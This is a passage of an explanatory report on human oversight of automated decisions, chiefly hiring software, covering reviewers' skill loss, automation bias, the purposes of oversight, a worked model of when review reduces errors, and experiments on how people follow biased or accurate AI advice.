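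Other studies found that AI did learners no harm, or even helped. In *Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners* (2023), beginners with a code generator got further and made fewer errors in training than those without one. When both groups then worked without it, they did equally well, including a week later. The generator group's training alternated between writing code with the generator and modifying code by hand, so they still got practice. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who had trained with detection software did better in later independent colonoscopies than those who had trained without it, though the study compared only six doctors, using past records.

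AI's effect on workers' skill seems to depend on whether it replaces practice or adds to it. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) tracks 10,419 competitive programmers from 2018 to 2025 and infers their AI use from patterns in their practice records. Stronger signs of AI use were associated with slower improvement among ordinary competitors, but not among those on the rosters of elite contests. Among newer competitors who reached a major contest that bans AI, those whose practice had shifted more towards these patterns tended to do better there. This is consistent with elite programmers using AI to practise better and others using it to practise less, but the study did not observe AI use directly and cannot rule out that stronger programmers would have improved anyway.

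None of this establishes that AI is reducing skill across the workforce. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that controlled experiments can measure what people learn but are small, while the large records of AI use do not show what users can do without it.

### Do people think less?

*The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) looked at everyday work instead. Researchers from Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University collected 936 examples of tasks that 319 knowledge workers had done with generative AI. Workers who had more confidence in the AI for a task reported less critical thinking, and workers with more confidence in their own ability reported more. Reasons for not thinking critically included time pressure and, in unfamiliar fields, not knowing how to improve the AI's answer.

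The survey relies on people's own accounts of their thinking and did not test their skills. Less thinking also does not always mean worse judgement, since it is sensible to spend less effort checking a tool that is nearly always right. The survey is better evidence that the work itself has changed. Respondents said they spent less effort gathering information and producing drafts, and more verifying and adapting the AI's output.

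The workers in Shao's survey expected AI to free up time for judgement, and some will get that benefit. But if the freed time goes into checking the AI's output, people will need the skills they used to practise by producing that output themselves.

### What skill loss means for the people who check

Suppose the recruiter who overruled the hiring software now reviews its rejections. She can spot a bad ranking because she has read thousands of applications. Her successor may have read only those the software ranked highly. He has the same authority to overrule it, but less experience on which to base his own judgement. That also makes him more prone to automation bias, the tendency to follow a recommendation without checking it enough.

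The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, an opinion article, concludes that better AI can weaken human oversight, because people hand over more of the work and get less practice. This is plausible, but weaker oversight does not always mean more mistakes. If software gets 10 decisions in 100 wrong and a skilled reviewer catches eight, two errors get through. If better software gets only two wrong and an unpractised reviewer catches one, one error gets through. The danger comes in abnormal conditions, which are what Bainbridge's plants kept their operators for. If the better software is suddenly wrong 10 times in 100, the unpractised reviewer, still catching half, misses five errors.

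An employer who relies on a reviewer in such conditions therefore needs to know how well she can do the work without the software, because years in the job don't guarantee that she can. The article recommends regular practice without AI, much as pilots must regularly fly without autopilot. Employers may find this hard to enforce. In an early pilot study for Shen and Tamkin's experiment, 35% of the programmers who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter still did so after a stricter warning.

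## What is human oversight for, and when is it meaningful?

An employer whose reviewer keeps her skills up still has to decide what she is there to do. The obvious purpose is to catch the software's mistakes, but employers and lawmakers also involve people in automated decisions for other reasons, and a reviewer who serves one purpose well can be useless for another.

### Nine roles for a person

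Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, complain that policymakers often insist on a person in the process without saying what the person should do. The three law professors describe nine possible roles, which one person can combine. For an employer with hiring software, they might look like this:

| Role | Purpose | Hiring example |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Fix errors, unsuitable results and bias | Reinstate an applicant whom the software misjudged |
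| Resilience | Take over or stop the system when it fails | Switch off the ranking when it starts rejecting everyone |
| Justificatory | Give reasons for a decision | Tell an applicant why she was rejected |
| Dignitary | Treat people as more than their data | Hear an applicant's side before deciding |
| Accountability | Bear legal or moral responsibility | Sign the rejection and answer for it |
| Stand-in | Show that someone has done something about the risks | Appear in the company's AI policy |
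| Friction | Slow the process down | Make mass rejections take days |
| Warm body | Preserve a human job | Keep the recruiter employed |
| Interface | Connect the system with the people who use it | Enter applicants' details and pass on results |

Human overseers can correct software when it has a fact wrong or applies a sensible rule to someone the rule doesn't fit. For example, a program that estimates the risk of a treatment may assume that doctors can give a blood transfusion, while the doctor knows that this patient is a Jehovah's Witness and would refuse one.

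Michigan's unemployment agency used software called MIDAS to accuse people of fraud, without a step for correcting its mistakes. MIDAS sent questionnaires to online mailboxes that many of the accused never checked, and began taking money from their wages and tax refunds if they didn't reply. A later audit found that 93% of these automated accusations were wrong. Where a person had reviewed the case, 44% were wrong, which is still a terrible error rate. The reviewers may not deserve credit for the whole difference, because the two sets of cases may have differed in other ways.

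The powers a human overseer needs depend on their role. Someone who corrects errors must be able to change the result. Someone who justifies a decision must understand why the software reached it, but need not be able to change it. Someone who is there only to take the blame needs no power. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone".

An employer could therefore give a reviewer ten minutes to phone each rejected applicant and explain the ranking, but no authority to reinstate anyone. She would justify decisions without correcting any. People may disagree about whether she would also protect the applicants' dignity. Some hold that a human presence is respectful in itself. Crootof and colleagues find it more plausible that respect comes from what the person does, such as letting someone contest the decision. On that view, a phone call that can't change anything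 is worth less. Another reviewer might reinstate the right applicants but never give the others a reason.

Roles can also conflict. Keeping drivers in automated trucks would protect their jobs but could cause more accidents. Professionals who want to keep their jobs tend to argue that they catch errors, which may be true. But if the aim is accuracy, better software might achieve it without them, so Crootof and colleagues want people to say openly when their aim is to protect jobs.

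### What does a reviewer need?

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, take reducing risk as the main purpose and ask what a person needs to achieve it. They arrive at four conditions:

- **Causal power** is the ability to change the system or its effects. A broken stop button gives the reviewer only a "pseudo-option", and so does an organisation that ignores her objections by default.
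- **Epistemic access** means knowing enough about the situation, including what the system is doing, what could go wrong and what an intervention would achieve.
- **Self-control** means being able to choose an action and carry it out. A severely sleep-deprived person may lack it, as may someone whose job of watching driverless cars is so dull that anyone's mind would wander.
- **Fitting intentions** means wanting to reduce the risks. A racist who oversees university admissions could meet the other three conditions and use them to overrule high rankings for people of colour.

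The first three conditions, they argue, also make a person morally responsible for an outcome, so an effective reviewer is a morally responsible person with the right intentions. An employer that withholds information or authority from a reviewer therefore also weakens its own case for blaming her. Lacking a meaningful choice also seems to affect how people see their own role. In an experiment involving a drone crash, *Don't blame me* (2026) found that participants without such a choice felt less knowledgeable, and less causally connected to the crash, than participants who had one.

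Good intentions are hard to secure. A human resources manager may have to make hiring fairer while inviting only the best candidates. If the only remedy for an unfair ranking is to invite people who look weaker on paper, her two duties conflict, even though she means well. Making reviewers accountable can also backfire. If a reviewer has to file a report when she overrules the software but not when she agrees with it, she may let doubtful outputs through. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) suggests that more motivating and satisfying work would encourage good intentions, but accepts that designers may not be able to stop someone with a conflicting interest.

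At work, the four conditions require that reviewers have the information, skill, time, motive and authority to change an outcome. They are more useful for diagnosing why oversight fails than for certifying that it works, because Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave open how much knowledge or power is enough. The answer differs between a factory robot and an admissions system. An employer can see on the screen whether its reviewer has an override button, but someone has to test her to find out whether she knows enough to use it well.

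### When the reviewer is a rubber stamp

In *Liable, but Not in Control?*, Wagner (2019) uses the term *quasi-automation* for decisions that are fully automated except that a person rubber-stamps them. Wagner's cases are self-driving cars, border searches prompted by airline passenger records, and content moderation on social media. The review is nominal, but the reviewer need not be lazy, since a recruiter with thirty seconds for each rejection may be working as hard as she can.

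*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS), uses the term more broadly, to include people whose decisions are influenced by a system's recommendations, even if they have real authority. From 2017, for example, police in Durham, England, used software that graded suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers still chose between custody and rehabilitation and could have overruled the software, but they frequently followed it. England's exam regulator had a different problem in 2020, when an algorithm gave about 40% of students lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Its external advisory group had no power to change how the algorithm was used.

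The broader definition risks treating all agreement as suspicious. A reviewer who reads 100 applications, forms her own view and agrees with the software every time leaves the same approval log as one who clicks "accept" without reading. To tell them apart, an employer has to see what each reviewer does when the software is wrong, perhaps by including some cases with known errors. Until then, it is sensible to follow the EDPS's advice that where people rely heavily on recommendations, the organisation should presume that the system is operating autonomously and put effective oversight in place. How much human involvement stops a decision from legally counting as automated is a separate question, and the answer differs between statutes.

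### Control beyond the individual reviewer

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven put less weight on the reviewer. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), written partly in response to the debate about autonomous weapons, they propose two conditions for such control. *Tracking* requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts. *Tracing* requires that the system's behaviour can be traced to at least one person involved in its design or use who understands what it can do and accepts moral responsibility for its effects.

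A system can meet these conditions without anyone approving each decision. The interlock that blocks reverse thrust in mid-air tracks a pilot's reason for using reverse thrust, which is to slow down after landing. If an employer wants reliable staff, hiring software that marks down every career gap fails to track that reason, because it can't distinguish a gap spent nursing a parent from any other. A reviewer who reads the covering letter can correct the result for one applicant, but the software will still mark down the next carer. Tracing also fails if the provider doesn't know how the employer uses the score and nobody at the employer understands how the software produces it.

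The tracking condition is hardest to apply when people's reasons conflict. A warehouse manager may want a faster pace while the pickers want a safer one, and the condition alone doesn't determine whose reasons a scheduling system should follow.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) turns the idea of organisation-wide control into a practical framework. It defines oversight as deliberate human activity to reduce a system's risks, and divides it into at least three layers. *Real-time* oversight deals with individual outputs, *systemic* oversight with patterns over many outputs, and *compliance* oversight with legal and contractual duties.

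One of their worked examples is software that transcribes recorded job interviews and scores each applicant's suitability from 0 to 100. Poor sound leads to transcription errors that can lower applicants' scores, especially if English isn't their first language. A hiring manager gets a warning about a bad recording and can ignore the score and assess the applicant herself. A technician monitors scores across groups of applicants, and a compliance officer judges whether any reported problem is a matter of fairness. Either of them can stop the software. This division makes sense because neither the manager nor the technician sees both individual applicants and patterns across groups. But when the team filled in its own template, it found that with two designated overseers, each may leave a problem to the other.

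Gaube and colleagues also distinguish three standards for effective oversight. The easiest requires a person to take over when the system fails or reaches its limits. The next requires her to detect its errors and decide whether to override them. The hardest, *synergy*, requires her to intervene when the system is wrong and rely on it when it is right, well enough that the two together do better than either alone.

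### When does review reduce errors?

A reviewer can meet the second standard, catch most of the errors and still make the results worse. Suppose software makes yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to reject an applicant, and a share *p* of them is wrong. A reviewer checks every decision and overturns a share *h* of the wrong ones and a share *f* of the right ones. Since there are only two possible answers, overturning a wrong decision corrects it, and overturning a right one creates an error.

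For each decision, review removes *h·p* errors on average and adds *f·(1 − p)*. It therefore lowers the number of errors only if

*h·p > f·(1 − p)*

If software makes 1,000 decisions with *p* = 5%, it gets 50 wrong and 950 right. A reviewer with *h* = 60% catches 30 of the errors and leaves 20. If she also overturns 5% of the right decisions, she adds 47.5 errors, and total errors rise from 50 to 67.5. If she overturns only 2%, she adds 19, and total errors fall to 39.

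Put more simply, the condition is that more than half of the reviewer's overrides must be right. In the first case, only 30 of her 77.5 changes were improvements. In the second, she made 49 changes, so the same 30 improvements were more than half.

Rearranging the condition gives the highest *f* that an employer can tolerate, *h·p/(1 − p)*. This limit shrinks as the software improves. With *h* still at 60%:

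| Share of outputs wrong (*p*) | Errors per 1,000 without review | Highest tolerable *f* | Errors per 1,000 if *f* = 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 200 | 15% | 96 |
| 10% | 100 | 6.7% | 58 |
| 5% | 50 | 3.2% | 39 |
| 2% | 20 | 1.2% | 27.6 |
| 1% | 10 | 0.6% | 23.8 |

The same reviewer removes over half of the worst system's errors but more than doubles the best system's errors, because a more accurate system leaves her fewer mistakes to correct and more correct decisions that she might wrongly overturn. When a system is wrong in 1% of cases (*p* = 1%), even a reviewer who caught every error would add more errors than she removed if she overturned slightly more than 1% of the correct decisions.

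These rates are invented, and real ones vary with the task and the person. They are also linked. Gaube and colleagues describe monitoring as signal detection, in which a reviewer gathers clues that something is wrong and intervenes once she has enough. If she becomes more suspicious, she catches more errors but also overturns more right decisions. To improve both rates, she needs better clues or more skill at reading them. The rates may also change as the software improves. Reviewers tend to pay less attention to a reliable system, which lowers *h*, but they may also overrule fewer right decisions, so the net effect is uncertain.

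An employer can also choose which decisions the reviewer checks. Suppose the software flags 100 of its 1,000 decisions as doubtful, and these include 30 of its 50 errors. If the careless reviewer, with *f* = 5%, checks only the flagged decisions, she catches 18 errors and adds 3.5, so the total falls to 35.5. If she checked all 1,000, it would rise to 67.5. Sterz and colleagues cite a similar method, in which the system proposes a set of answers that is very likely to include the right one, and a person chooses only if the set contains more than one. This made joint decisions more accurate for certain tasks. But the software must be able to identify its own doubtful cases, and the EDPS warns that many systems can't do this reliably.

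### What the calculation leaves out

The calculation treats all errors as equally bad, but a good applicant whom the software wrongly rejects may lose a job, while a reviewer who wrongly reinstates a weak one may only waste an interview. In the case where errors rose to 67.5, review would still be worthwhile if each error the reviewer caught mattered at least 1.6 times as much as each one she added. The applicant loses the job and the employer pays for the interview, so an employer that considers only its own costs will want less review than applicants would.

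A single detection rate also doesn't show which errors get through. The recruiter and the software may have learned from the same past hires, and both may undervalue people with career gaps, such as carers. She could then catch 60% of errors overall but almost none of those that affect carers. Seeing the software's answer first can make this worse. Sterz and colleagues note that a judge who sees a "high risk" score is more likely to notice evidence that fits it. They suggest that people form their own view before seeing the output, so that their mistakes are less likely to match the system's.

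An employer can also compare the reviewed system with any human process it replaces. If recruiters working unaided would get 150 of the 1,000 decisions wrong, the reviewed system's 67.5 errors are a big improvement, even though the software would make fewer errors without a reviewer.

Oversight may also serve purposes other than accuracy. A reviewer who adds errors can still give reasons, hear objections or slow down a process that moves too fast. Crootof and colleagues call it "debatably worthwhile" to sacrifice accuracy for dignity, and "probably problematic" to do so just to have someone to blame. An employer that accepts more errors for the sake of dignity should at least know how many errors the reviewer adds.

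### Do oversight rules protect bad systems?

By the same calculation, review helps most when the software is worst, but very bad software may not be worth using at all. Green (2022) raises a related but broader objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, which surveys 41 policies. Green argues that people are generally unable to provide the oversight these policies expect, so the policies legitimise faulty and controversial systems without fixing them, create a false sense of security, and help agencies and vendors avoid accountability.

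When critics say that a proposed system makes too many mistakes, an agency can answer that a person will have the final say. This may satisfy the critics even if nobody has checked whether that person can spot the mistakes. If the system then causes harm, the agency can blame the reviewer, and the vendor can say that its product only gave advice. Michigan responded to a class-action lawsuit by promising to involve a person in every finding of fraud, although 44% of the accusations that people had reviewed were wrong.

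In a podcast from the Oxford Internet Institute, the researcher Johann Laux said that people tend to trust an AI system more when they hear that a human is in the loop. He added that this trust is misplaced if the human is ineffective.

Green proposes that institutions justify a system before they use it. An agency would first have to show that an algorithm is appropriate for the decision and produce evidence that its planned human oversight works. The public would then review this justification through a democratic process, and the agency could adopt the system only with approval.

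The most direct reply is that oversight can be improved. Sterz and colleagues read the evidence as mixed, and point to cases where operators did find errors in automated systems and to research on what helps them. They acknowledge that remedies such as training reviewers or showing them confidence scores have had inconsistent effects. This supports Green's demand for evidence, since an employer can't assume that a remedy that worked elsewhere will work for its own reviewers. But it doesn't support giving up on reviewers altogether, because employers can change some of the conditions they work under, such as time pressure. When Green discussed Google's spam protection for Gmail in 2025, he named tight schedules and heavy caseloads among the problems, according to the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025).

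Like Green, Crootof and colleagues object to adding a person as an afterthought, but they take no side on whether to delegate a decision to software. They want regulators to say what the person is for and then regulate the people, software and organisation together. American railway rules already do some of this. They require designers of certain train-control systems to allow for operators' limited memory and ability to process information, and to keep operators actively involved for at least 30 minutes at a time. Such detailed rules are expensive, and Crootof and colleagues concede that they may be harder to justify where failures don't injure or kill people.

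Goldenfein, in *Three legal forms of human oversight of AI and ADM*, is more pessimistic about the evidence but doubts that it supports general conclusions, because much of it comes from highly stylised experiments. He distinguishes legal regimes that treat the overseer as a final decision-maker, as a system operator or as an input to a supply chain. Each regime gives the overseer a different relationship with the organisation that controls the automation. A finding about judges who make final decisions may therefore have little bearing on contractors who check outputs for a supplier.

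The harm oversight rules do also depends on what would happen without them. A rule that lets an agency use a bad system if it adds a reviewer is harmful when the agency would otherwise have rejected the system. But if the agency would have used it anyway, as Michigan did with MIDAS, even a mediocre reviewer may spare some people a false accusation. Green's first stage deals with this problem by putting the decision about whether to use the system before the decision about who should review it.

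Laux describes a cheap approach in which an employer gives the reviewer two sheets of paper explaining that bias and errors are bad, then ticks a box to say that it has instructed her. He would prefer to test whether she works as the instructions intend, but admits that this is slow and costly. Testing can also be hard to do before the system is in use, because a reviewer may behave differently in a trial than after six months of real cases. For most hiring software, a limited pilot with regular testing seems a reasonable compromise, provided that the employer is willing to drop the software if the results are bad.

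Green was writing about governments, and a private employer has no electorate to approve its plans. The closest equivalent is probably a German works council, which could refuse to agree to monitoring software until the employer showed that its human reviewers catch the software's errors. But a works council represents current employees, so applicants rejected by hiring software would still have no say.

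## Can people tell when an AI system is wrong?

Researchers have run hundreds of experiments in which people work with AI. The most useful ones compare people alone, the AI system alone and the two together, because only that comparison shows what each contributed. In these experiments, people often fail to tell good advice from bad, especially on tasks where the system is better than they are.

### Complacency and automation bias

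*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews experiments on how people use automated systems and decision aids. Complacency means monitoring a system too little to notice that something has gone wrong. It occurs when people are doing several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for their attention. Automation bias means following a system's recommendation too readily when making a decision. Researchers had usually treated the two separately, but Parasuraman and Manzey explain both with a single model based on attention.

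A recruiter shows complacency if she spends the morning on the phone while software ranks applicants and doesn't notice that it has stopped processing the second page of every résumé. She shows automation bias if she opens an application, sees a score of 31 and rejects the applicant even though the experience she wants is on the screen.

Neither is simply laziness, because software that is nearly always right seems to need little checking. But the recruiter doesn't know in advance which cases the software will get wrong.

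People can also make the opposite mistake and reject good advice because it comes from software, which is called *algorithm aversion*. So a reviewer who often overrules the software may not be good at spotting its errors.

### When the person is the better judge

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together, which gave 370 comparisons. The paper put results from different tasks on one scale using Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of scores).

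On average, people working with AI did much better than people working alone (*g* = 0.64). But they did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). If only performance on these tasks mattered, it would on average have been better to use the better of the two alone.

The second comparison is strict, because an employer may not know in advance whether people or the AI will do better. Choosing the better score afterwards can also favour whichever scored higher by luck, which would make the combination look slightly worse than it is. Neither point explains why the results differed so much between experiments. The combination beat both people and the AI where people were better than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but fell well short of the AI alone where the AI was better (*g* = −0.54).

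One team's experiments show the difference clearly, because they used the same kind of participants, the same screen layout and an equally accurate AI for different tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

People asked to identify fake hotel reviews did hardly better than chance. The AI's advice raised their accuracy a lot, to 69%, but they would have reached 73% by accepting all of it, so they were wrong more often than right when they rejected it. In the bird task, people must have accepted the AI's answer in many cases where they would otherwise have been wrong, while still correcting many of its mistakes.

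Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves and when to trust the AI. This is plausible, because someone who knows how to identify birds can use the same knowledge to recognise a wrong identification. But it remains a hypothesis, since the experiments compared different tasks and did not vary people's skill at the same task. If it is right, employers have most reason to adopt AI for the tasks where their staff may be poor at overseeing it, because those are the tasks it does better than staff.

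The results also varied by type of task. In decision tasks, where people chose from a fixed set of options, humans and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.27). In creation tasks, such as writing a text or making an image, they did slightly better (*g* = 0.19). Only 34 comparisons involved creation, too few to rule out a true gain of zero, but the difference between the two types of task was statistically significant.

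The likely reason is that creative work is easier to divide. Someone writing a report may know what it has to say and leave the routine paragraphs to the AI. In most of the decision experiments, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then chose between the two answers. Only three of the 106 experiments assigned the person and the AI separate parts of a task in advance. A recruiter checking a ranking is in the same position as the people in the decision experiments.

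### Has generative AI changed the result?

Most of the AI in those experiments was not generative. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the studies and extract the numbers. By October 26, 2026, the new analysis covered 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier one.

Again, people with AI outperformed people alone (*g* = 0.53) but did worse than whichever was better, people alone or AI alone (*g* = −0.35, confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18). The second figure comes from only 54 experiments, because most researchers still do not test the AI alone. It shrinks to −0.20 without the eight most unusual experiments, so these results do not show that the losses have grown since 2024.

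The AI alone was significantly better than people alone in decision tasks, but their performance was closer in creation tasks. Combinations of people and AI also did better when each handled different parts of the work. This fits the explanation of the 2024 results, but experiments that divide the work may also differ in other ways, and Vaccaro and colleagues call for controlled tests.

The analysis includes only peer-reviewed experiments, which take time to publish, so the models in it are probably older than those in use in late 2026. Newer models are better at many tasks, which should improve the performance of people who use them. But it also means that the person is more often a worse judge than the AI, and in such cases the person and the AI together have tended to perform worse than the AI alone.

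### Do people correct biased advice?

Employers and lawmakers often rely on a human reviewer to prevent discrimination. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested this with 528 Americans recruited online. In each round, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. Two candidates were White men and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men. Their names and their memberships of student and heritage associations signalled their race. A separate group had rated these four men's work histories as about equally good. The fifth candidate was unqualified.

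Participants received no AI advice in the first round. In the other three, they saw recommendations that they thought came from an AI system but that the researchers had set. Neutral advice recommended one White and one non-White candidate. Severely biased advice recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other. Moderately biased advice favoured either White or non-White candidates, about as often as three real language models had favoured White candidates in a simulation.

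Since participants chose three people, anyone who avoided the unqualified candidate had to choose two from one group and one from the other. The table gives the estimated share of rounds in which they chose both White candidates:

| Advice | High-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| Neutral | 49% | 54% |
| Moderately favours White candidates | 75% | 70% |
| Severely favours White candidates | 90% | 85% |
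| Moderately favours the others | 25% | 23% |
| Severely favours the others | 9% | 14% |

When the advice was moderately biased, people's choices were about as biased as the advice. For high-status jobs, for example, the software favoured White candidates 74% of the time and people did so 75% of the time. The advice also influenced people who considered it poor. When it severely favoured non-White candidates for high-status jobs, these people were 44.6% less likely to prefer White candidates than with no advice.

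The University of Washington (2025) reports that people followed severely biased AI advice about 90% of the time. It interprets the remaining 10% as a sign that people may recognise the bias, but not strongly enough to cancel its effect. People may also have had other reasons for rejecting the advice in some of those cases, such as liking one candidate's work history.

The experiment is good evidence that reviewers can pass on a system's bias, but it doesn't show that they would follow a recommendation to choose a clearly worse candidate. The four main candidates were equally qualified, so the advice worked as a tie-breaker, and following it didn't mean choosing someone less qualified. Participants also had little chance to detect moderate bias, because each saw only one shortlist from the moderately biased system, and a single shortlist with two White men on it looks ordinary.

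### What do professionals do when their own money is at stake?

The JRC ran a larger experiment with people who hire and lend for a living, reported by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. The researchers first recruited 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany as "applicants". Each applicant spent five minutes adding up sets of four numbers. Each also received some money that tripled in value, and decided how much of it to return to the lender. These results gave the researchers a score for how well each applicant would have performed, which is rarely available in real hiring.

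They then trained software to predict the scores. A "generic" version used applicants' gender and nationality along with their age, education, income and interview score, and it strongly favoured men and slightly favoured Germans. A "fair" version left out gender and nationality.

In the summer of 2023, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. About a third had no AI, a third the fair version and a third the generic version. Human resources staff earned more if the person they hired had added up more numbers, and bankers earned more if their borrower had returned more money. The researchers told professionals with the generic version that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, and told those with the fair version that it would prevent this.

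The professionals followed both versions equally often, but did not follow either very often. Even when the software graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose the higher-graded applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Most of them would have earned significantly more by always following the advice. As a group, those with AI earned no more than those without it.

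The AI's advice still affected who the professionals chose. Without AI, they favoured women and Germans over otherwise similar applicants. With the fair version, the preference for women disappeared but bias over nationality did not decrease. With the generic version, the professionals discriminated against women and Italians. The European Commission (2025) concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it.

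That conclusion is reasonable, since an explicit warning did not make people follow the discriminatory software less. But they may have understood the warning and decided that it didn't matter. They earned money for picking good performers, so if they thought gender predicted performance, they had a reason to use it. Follow-up interviews with 13 of them found that participants saw their role as representing their employer and put the company's interests above their own view of fairness. Reviewers who think this way need different instructions more than they need help noticing discrimination.

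Gaudeul and colleagues describe their findings as algorithm aversion, which seems to contradict the American experiment, where people copied the advice closely. The difference may come from the choices people faced. The American participants chose among equally good candidates, so they had little reason to disagree with the software. The European professionals chose between applicants who differed in age, education, income and other ways, and they had just told the researchers which of these they cared about. Their preferences influenced their choices about as much with either version of the AI as without it.

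Neither group was very good at telling good advice from bad. The Americans accepted most of the advice they saw, while the Europeans ignored much of it and lost money because it was mostly good. An employer who looked only at how often people overruled the software might still think the Europeans were the more careful reviewers.

### Does better software make people careless?

If complacency is a response to reliable systems, more accurate software should make people check less. Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, gives a simple model of how this could lead to worse decisions. A recruiter has to decide whether to interview a candidate. The software gives her a signal, which she uses to work out how likely the candidate is to be good. She can accept the software's answer, or investigate at a cost *C* and be certain to get the answer right.

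If being right is worth 1, investigating is worth 1 − *C* and accepting the answer is worth the probability that it is correct. She therefore investigates only if the probability that the software is wrong exceeds *C*.

Suppose *C* is 0.1. If the software is 80% likely to be right about each candidate, the recruiter investigates them all and makes no mistakes. If it improves to 95%, she investigates none and gets one in 20 wrong, so her decisions are worse even though the software is more accurate. The errors disappear again only when the software is nearly perfect.

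The recruiter in this model is behaving sensibly, because giving up a little accuracy saves her a lot of work. Her employer may be worse off, because it bears the mistakes but not the effort. The model also assumes that a recruiter who makes the effort always finds the right answer. Dell'Acqua makes this assumption to simplify the mathematics and argues that the same tension would remain without it, but the assumption matters a lot when comparing the model with real recruiters.

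To test the idea, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 résumés each for a software engineering job and rewarded them for choosing well. The recruiters had to judge candidates on maths ability alone. The résumés came from an international survey of adult skills that included a maths test, so every decision had a right answer. Recruiters worked with no AI, a lower-quality AI, a high-quality AI or a perfect one, and they knew which.

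Recruiters with the lower-quality AI spent more time on each résumé, were less likely to select the recommended candidate automatically, and judged candidates more accurately than those with the high-quality AI. They also improved over time. These effects came from the experienced recruiters. Judging independently helped them when the AI was mediocre but hurt them when it was perfect, because every disagreement with it was then a mistake.

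The economist Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, draws nearly the opposite lesson from the same data. The high-quality AI was right about 85% of the time and the lower-quality one about 75%. Collins calculates from the study's regression results that recruiters were right 72.3% of the time without AI, 75.4% with the lower-quality AI and 74.4% with the high-quality AI. The two groups with AI were only one percentage point apart, but recruiters with the high-quality AI did more than ten points worse than that AI would have done alone.

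To lose that much accuracy, the reviewers must have gone against the software's advice on at least one résumé in ten. They paid less attention than the other group but still overruled the software, mostly when it was right. On this evidence, the employer would have done better if the reviewers had always followed its advice.

Collins also doubts that the difference between the two groups would appear in a new experiment. It was clearest on a measure that accounted for recruiters' confidence in each decision, but even there it was only just statistically significant. The descriptions of the two AIs differed in several small ways, such as "very well" versus "well", so nobody can tell which words made recruiters behave differently. Collins is more optimistic about the finding that recruiters with the better AI spent less time and effort.

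Collins would remove recruiters from simple prediction tasks like this one. His position is hard to dispute if accuracy is the only aim and the software has proved more accurate than they are. But recruiters seldom choose people only for their maths, and an employer rarely knows how often its hiring software is right.

### How well do the experiments represent real work?

An employer could reasonably object that its reviewers are trained, know the job and face consequences for mistakes, unlike someone paid $8.65 for 25 minutes online. In about 15% of the rounds in the American experiment, participants chose the unqualified candidate, whose work history was for a different job, which suggests that not everyone was reading carefully. Wilson and colleagues excluded those rounds. In the 2026 analysis, crowdworkers, who do small online tasks for pay, benefited less from AI than other participants,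 although the 2024 analysis found no significant difference between types of participant.

The two experiments with professionals partly answer the objection. The participants knew the field and earned more for better decisions, yet the Europeans did no better with AI than without it, and the recruiters were much less accurate than the better AI. Experience did not reliably help the recruiters either. But in neither experiment did the professionals do quite what they do at work. A banker has no special skill in guessing who will return money in a game, and nobody risked a lawsuit or a ruined reputation. Some of the Europeans also questioned the researchers' choice of applicant characteristics and how the software presented its advice.

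Professionals can benefit from AI in real work. In the Norwegian colonoscopy trial, less experienced doctors found more polyps while the detection software was on. This is evidence that the software drew their attention to polyps they would have missed, but responding to such prompts is easier than noticing what the software itself has missed.

Real reviewers also have months to learn a system's weaknesses, while most experiments last less than an hour. The extra time helps only if reviewers find out when they were wrong. The Europeans complained that they got no feedback on their own performance or the AI's, and recruiters usually get no feedback on the candidates they reject.

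Another objection is that the AI systems in these experiments are wrong too often. The AI was wrong 27% of the time in the hotel and bird tasks, and Dell'Acqua's two imperfect systems were wrong about 15% and 25% of the time. Researchers need such high rates to get enough errors to study. A recruiter reviewing 44 résumés would see six or seven errors at a 15% error rate, while most recruiters would see none at 1%.

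But this objection probably makes the results look worse for oversight. People in an experiment have reason to stay alert because they expect a test and see frequent errors. A reviewer whose software is wrong once in 100 cases has neither reason, and she may be doing two other jobs at the same time. Unrealistic error rates could therefore make the experiments too optimistic about reviewers, although unrealistic stakes could have the opposite effect.

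To find out which matters more, researchers would need to watch reviewers at work and know the right answer in each case. In hiring, they can seldom even watch the reviewers. "Getting access to real-world hiring data is almost impossible," said Aylin Caliskan, the senior researcher on the American study, citing privacy and the sensitivity of the data.

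## Do explanations help people judge an AI system?

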